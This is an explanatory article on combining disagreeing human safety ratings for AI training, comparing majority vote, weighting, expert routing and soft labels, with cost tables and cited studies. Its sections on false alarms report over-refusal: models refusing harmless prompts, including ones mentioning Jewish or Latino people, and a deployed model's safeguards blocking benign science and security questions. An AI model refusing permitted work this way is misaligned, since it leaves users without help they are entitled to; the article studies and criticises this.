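A model can apply a specialist's written rule to every item at little cost. Suppose the pharmacist lists the dangerous drug combinations, and a model applying the list is as accurate as the specialists in the example pool. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag 45 of the 50 harmful ones and about 48 safe ones. If the pharmacist then checked those 93 replies, and the pharmacist's mistakes were independent of the model's, the process would catch 81 percent of the harmful replies. When an expert instead checked every reply flagged by at least one of three ordinary raters, the process caught 53.5 percent and took 165 expert readings.

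OpenAI uses a similar sequence for biology and self-harm, where small, fast models pick out the relevant content and a reasoning model examines it. The company can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, so it can quickly add newly discovered harms. But OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computing power.

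Models are also more consistent than people, who sometimes contradict their own earlier ratings, but that means they repeat their mistakes consistently too. If the pharmacist's list leaves out a combination, the model may pass every reply that recommends it, without even an occasional flag to reveal the gap. A project could look for such gaps by having specialists rate a sample of passed replies without seeing the model's labels, since people tend to confirm a label a model has already proposed.

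## Which remedy works best, and what do false alarms cost?

Most studies test one remedy against majority vote, each on its own data, so their results are hard to compare. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the same ratings and training method throughout and changed only how they handled disagreement.

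The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's replies to prompts about gender, many of them written to provoke a bad answer. Each person rated five replies for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. Each reply had about three raters, who gave identical ratings only about 15 percent of the time. The researchers then trained seven small "uncensored" models on five versions of the toxicity ratings, and had GPT-4o mini score the toxicity of the models' new replies from 0 to 1.

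| Ratings used in training | Labels available | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average for each reply | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater per reply | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous replies only | about 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping every rating was 53 percent more effective than majority vote, but it also gave the models three times as many labels to learn from. They describe no step to equalise the amount of data for this comparison, although they did equalise it when comparing ratings from different demographic groups. The unanimous set had only about a twentieth of the labels, so its poor result is weak evidence against consensus itself.

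Comparing averaging with majority vote is fairer, since each produces one label per reply. Averaging still did 45 percent better than majority vote, and almost as well as keeping every rating. An average doesn't preserve the disagreement, because ratings of 1, 1 and 4 produce the same label as three ratings of 2. But it does let a single objection change the label, which may explain most of the gain.

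The size of the gap may be different for simple safe/unsafe labels, because three raters choosing between two labels can't tie. On a five-point scale, three raters often give three different ratings. When that happened, the team's "majority vote" was one rater's answer picked at random, which probably explains why the two methods scored so similarly.

The experiment also measured general toxicity rather than the harms that only a few raters notice, so a friendly but dangerous answer about a decongestant would score close to zero. The team did not test whether the trained models refused harmless requests more often, and a model that politely refused everything would have received an excellent toxicity score.

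### What happens if the minority's label wins?

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, tried the opposite of majority vote on two sexism datasets, giving each post the label that the fewest raters had chosen. In one dataset, where five crowdworkers had judged each tweet, this raised the share of tweets labelled sexist only slightly, from 31 to 34 percent, but the predictions of models trained on the new labels changed much more. BERT classified 43 percent of tweets as sexist, up from 31 percent, and RoBERTa, a similar model, classified 49 percent as sexist, up from 28 percent.

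The minority rule barely changes the overall share of tweets labeled "sexist", but it changes many individual labels. Because there are only two labels, it reverses the label on every tweet that raters disagreed about, roughly 34 percent of the total. About 18 percent of tweets must have gained a "sexist" label while 16 percent lost one. The rule therefore removes "sexist" labels that most raters supported almost as often as it adds ones that only a minority supported. Pandya and colleagues used it to study what majority vote leaves out, but it would make a poor safety rule. Labeling a tweet sexist whenever at least one rater flagged it would have kept both kinds of flag, but it would have labeled half of the tweets sexist.

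The other dataset sorts sexist posts into 11 kinds. Five of the subtler or more harmful kinds, such as backhanded compliments and dehumanisation, made up 26 percent of the minority labels, 11 percent of the majority labels and 12 percent of the expert labels. Another breakdown in the paper, however, shows a gap of only a few percentage points. Raters who clicked at random would also produce more of the rare labels. To check for this, an expert read 100 disputed posts from each dataset and judged the disagreement valid in 69 percent of one sample and 76 percent of the other. The expert considered the rest noise, and a rule that favours minority labels would add that noise to the training data.

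Changing the rule may not make safety labels consistent either. In a 2024 workshop paper, *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant analysed safety labels from a demographically diverse group of raters. They found that the labels contradicted one another and that existing ways of combining them did not remove the contradictions. These methods also erased differences that appear only when two traits, such as race and gender, are considered together.

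### Do comparisons favour weighting?

Simulations support weighting if the method estimates each rater's errors separately for each class. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five ratings per item, majority vote was right 87.3 percent of the time. Giving each rater a single reliability score raised this only to 88.1 percent, while Dawid-Skene, which estimates errors by class, reached 94.4 percent. Without the two bad raters, the single score had no advantage over majority vote. When raters made different mistakes on different classes, as they do with rare harms, Dawid-Skene's lead over majority vote grew to between 9 and 11 percentage points.

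*STABLEVAL* (2026) simulated a mixture of strict and lenient raters judging AI systems. Majority vote became less accurate and less stable, while Dawid-Skene largely stayed accurate and stable. So did a method that combines weighting with the idea behind soft labels by scoring systems with probabilities instead of final labels. But in both studies, the researchers decided how the simulated raters would err, and Dawid-Skene does well when errors follow the pattern it assumes.

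A comparison on real labels is harder to interpret. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped raters who tended to agree and trained a model to predict each group's label. Across 13 hate-speech datasets, the best version averaged 73.9, compared with 61.2 for a model trained on majority labels. The score, macro F1, gives each class equal weight. But they took the majority label as correct, so the score doesn't measure whether the model preserved minority flags. The baseline was also weak, scoring 47.4 on the English data, about what a model would get by calling every post harmless.

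None of these experiments includes routing, but the example pool allows a rough comparison at similar cost if we assume that an outside expert's reading costs ten times as much as an ordinary one.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 replies, in ordinary readings | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters, any flag goes to the right expert | 4,650 | 53.5% | 0.7% |
| Five raters, two flags needed | 5,000 | 38.8% | 2.3% |
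| Five raters, only known specialists' flags count | 5,000 | 62.9% | 4.9% |
| The same, with one specialist on every panel | 5,000 | 90% | 5% |

Routing beats a lower threshold on both measures. Counting only the specialists' flags catches more harm than routing does, but with seven times as many false alarms. The last row uses the same people as the row above it. A fifth of the pool are specialists, enough to put one on every panel of five, whereas random assignment leaves a third of panels without any. Once a developer knows who the specialists are, choosing what they rate helps more than adjusting their votes afterwards. The example favors routing, however, because it has only one kind of harm, and no panel of five could include a specialist for every kind.

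### What do false alarms cost users?

A chatbot trained on labels that mark too many safe replies as harmful may learn to refuse harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) notes that existing safety training often causes over-refusal while making models better at resisting malicious requests.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both faults in 21 models with publicly available weights, using other language models as judges. The table gives results on a benchmark that includes harmless but dangerous-looking prompts.

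| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Airavata refused the most harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to many harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. The result doesn't show that a developer can lower a flagging threshold without causing more false alarms, because it compares models with different training, not two thresholds for one model. The models are also smaller and older than today's leading ones.

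Leading models still stop some harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it routed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company reported that these safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The figure includes correct triggers, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

An average false-alarm rate can also obscure large differences between subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 hand over about 8 percent of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions, while Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic said the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives but would still block some benign uses. These safeguards reflect a deliberate choice of safety margin and aren't evidence about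 how raters' votes were combined, but a one-flag rule could cause similarly uneven false alarms.

### What if the minority says "harmless"?

The dissenters described so far mostly saw harm that others missed, but sometimes dissenters know that something others consider harmful is harmless. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in this dialect.

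*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) found that more conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to call African American English toxic but less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A developer can't correct both errors by changing the number of flags required, because a lower threshold would catch more anti-Black posts but also wrongly flag more posts in African American English.

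Suppose a panel has one speaker of the dialect and two outsiders. Each outsider wrongly flags 40 percent of harmless posts in the dialect, and the speaker wrongly flags 5 percent. If the raters err independently, majority vote flags 18 percent of these posts. A one-flag rule, under which the speaker can add a flag but not remove one, flags 66 percent.

Weighting can use the speaker's pass. Suppose also that a tenth of posts in the dialect are abusive, and that the outsiders flag 80 percent of the abusive posts and the speaker 90 percent. If both outsiders flag a post and the speaker passes it, Bayes' theorem gives only a 4 percent chance that it is abusive, although it would be labeled harmful under majority vote. The method needs separate error rates for posts in this dialect, because the outsiders may be reliable on other posts. Sending the post to another speaker could also clear it.

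Some proposed remedies can correct missed harms but not false alarms. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules that marked as unsafe some conversations the majority had judged safe. They suggest adding these rules to a model of the majority's judgments, so that it accounts for harm flagged by any group. But adding a rule to these models can only make them mark more conversations as unsafe, so it would not help people who object that outsiders misread their ordinary speech.

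Over-refusal can also affect the groups that a safety policy is meant to protect. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 percent of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people and 12 percent of those mentioning Latino people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas did not trace these refusals to training labels, so minority flags may not have contributed to them.

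### How do the remedies compare?

All three remedies need more data than one final label per item. *NUTMEG* (2025), which is meant to separate a group's real views from careless answers, needed more ratings per item in its simulations as the group became smaller, because small panels often include no one from the group.

Developers can also undo a remedy by tuning it to match the majority label. Davani and colleagues warn against weighting individual raters' predictions solely for this purpose, which could leave minorities worse off than under an ordinary majority vote.

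The benefit of routing depends on what the experts are asked to do. He and colleagues compared three ways of using experts to improve a labelling guide. Accuracy rose most when experts labelled disputed items and explained their reasons, as in the method described earlier. Having experts answer questions took more writing and raised accuracy less. Having them edit the guide directly took the least writing but raised accuracy little or not at all.

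The table compares the remedies using the earlier distinction between sampling loss, where nobody on the panel can recognise the harm, and aggregation loss, where somebody flags the harm but is outvoted.

| | Weighting or a lower threshold | Routing to experts | Labels that keep the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | Several ratings per item; for weighting, rater identifiers and preferably test items with known harms | A list of risky topics or a first round of ratings, and access to the right experts | Every rating, from large panels; rater identifiers if the model predicts individuals |
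| **Loss repaired** | Aggregation loss | Sampling loss if the topic triggers the review; aggregation loss if a flag does | Aggregation loss, if the final decision uses the stored split |
| **Typical failure** | Specialists lose weight because they disagree, or a low threshold lets through too many false alarms | Nobody flags the item, or an expert in the wrong field dismisses a correct flag | An average or a 0.5 cut-off lets the majority win after all |
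| **Disagreement suited** | Questions of fact on which some raters are known to be more reliable | Questions of fact that an expert can check, and unclear rules that an expert can help rewrite | Differences in values, and cases where nobody yet knows why raters disagree |
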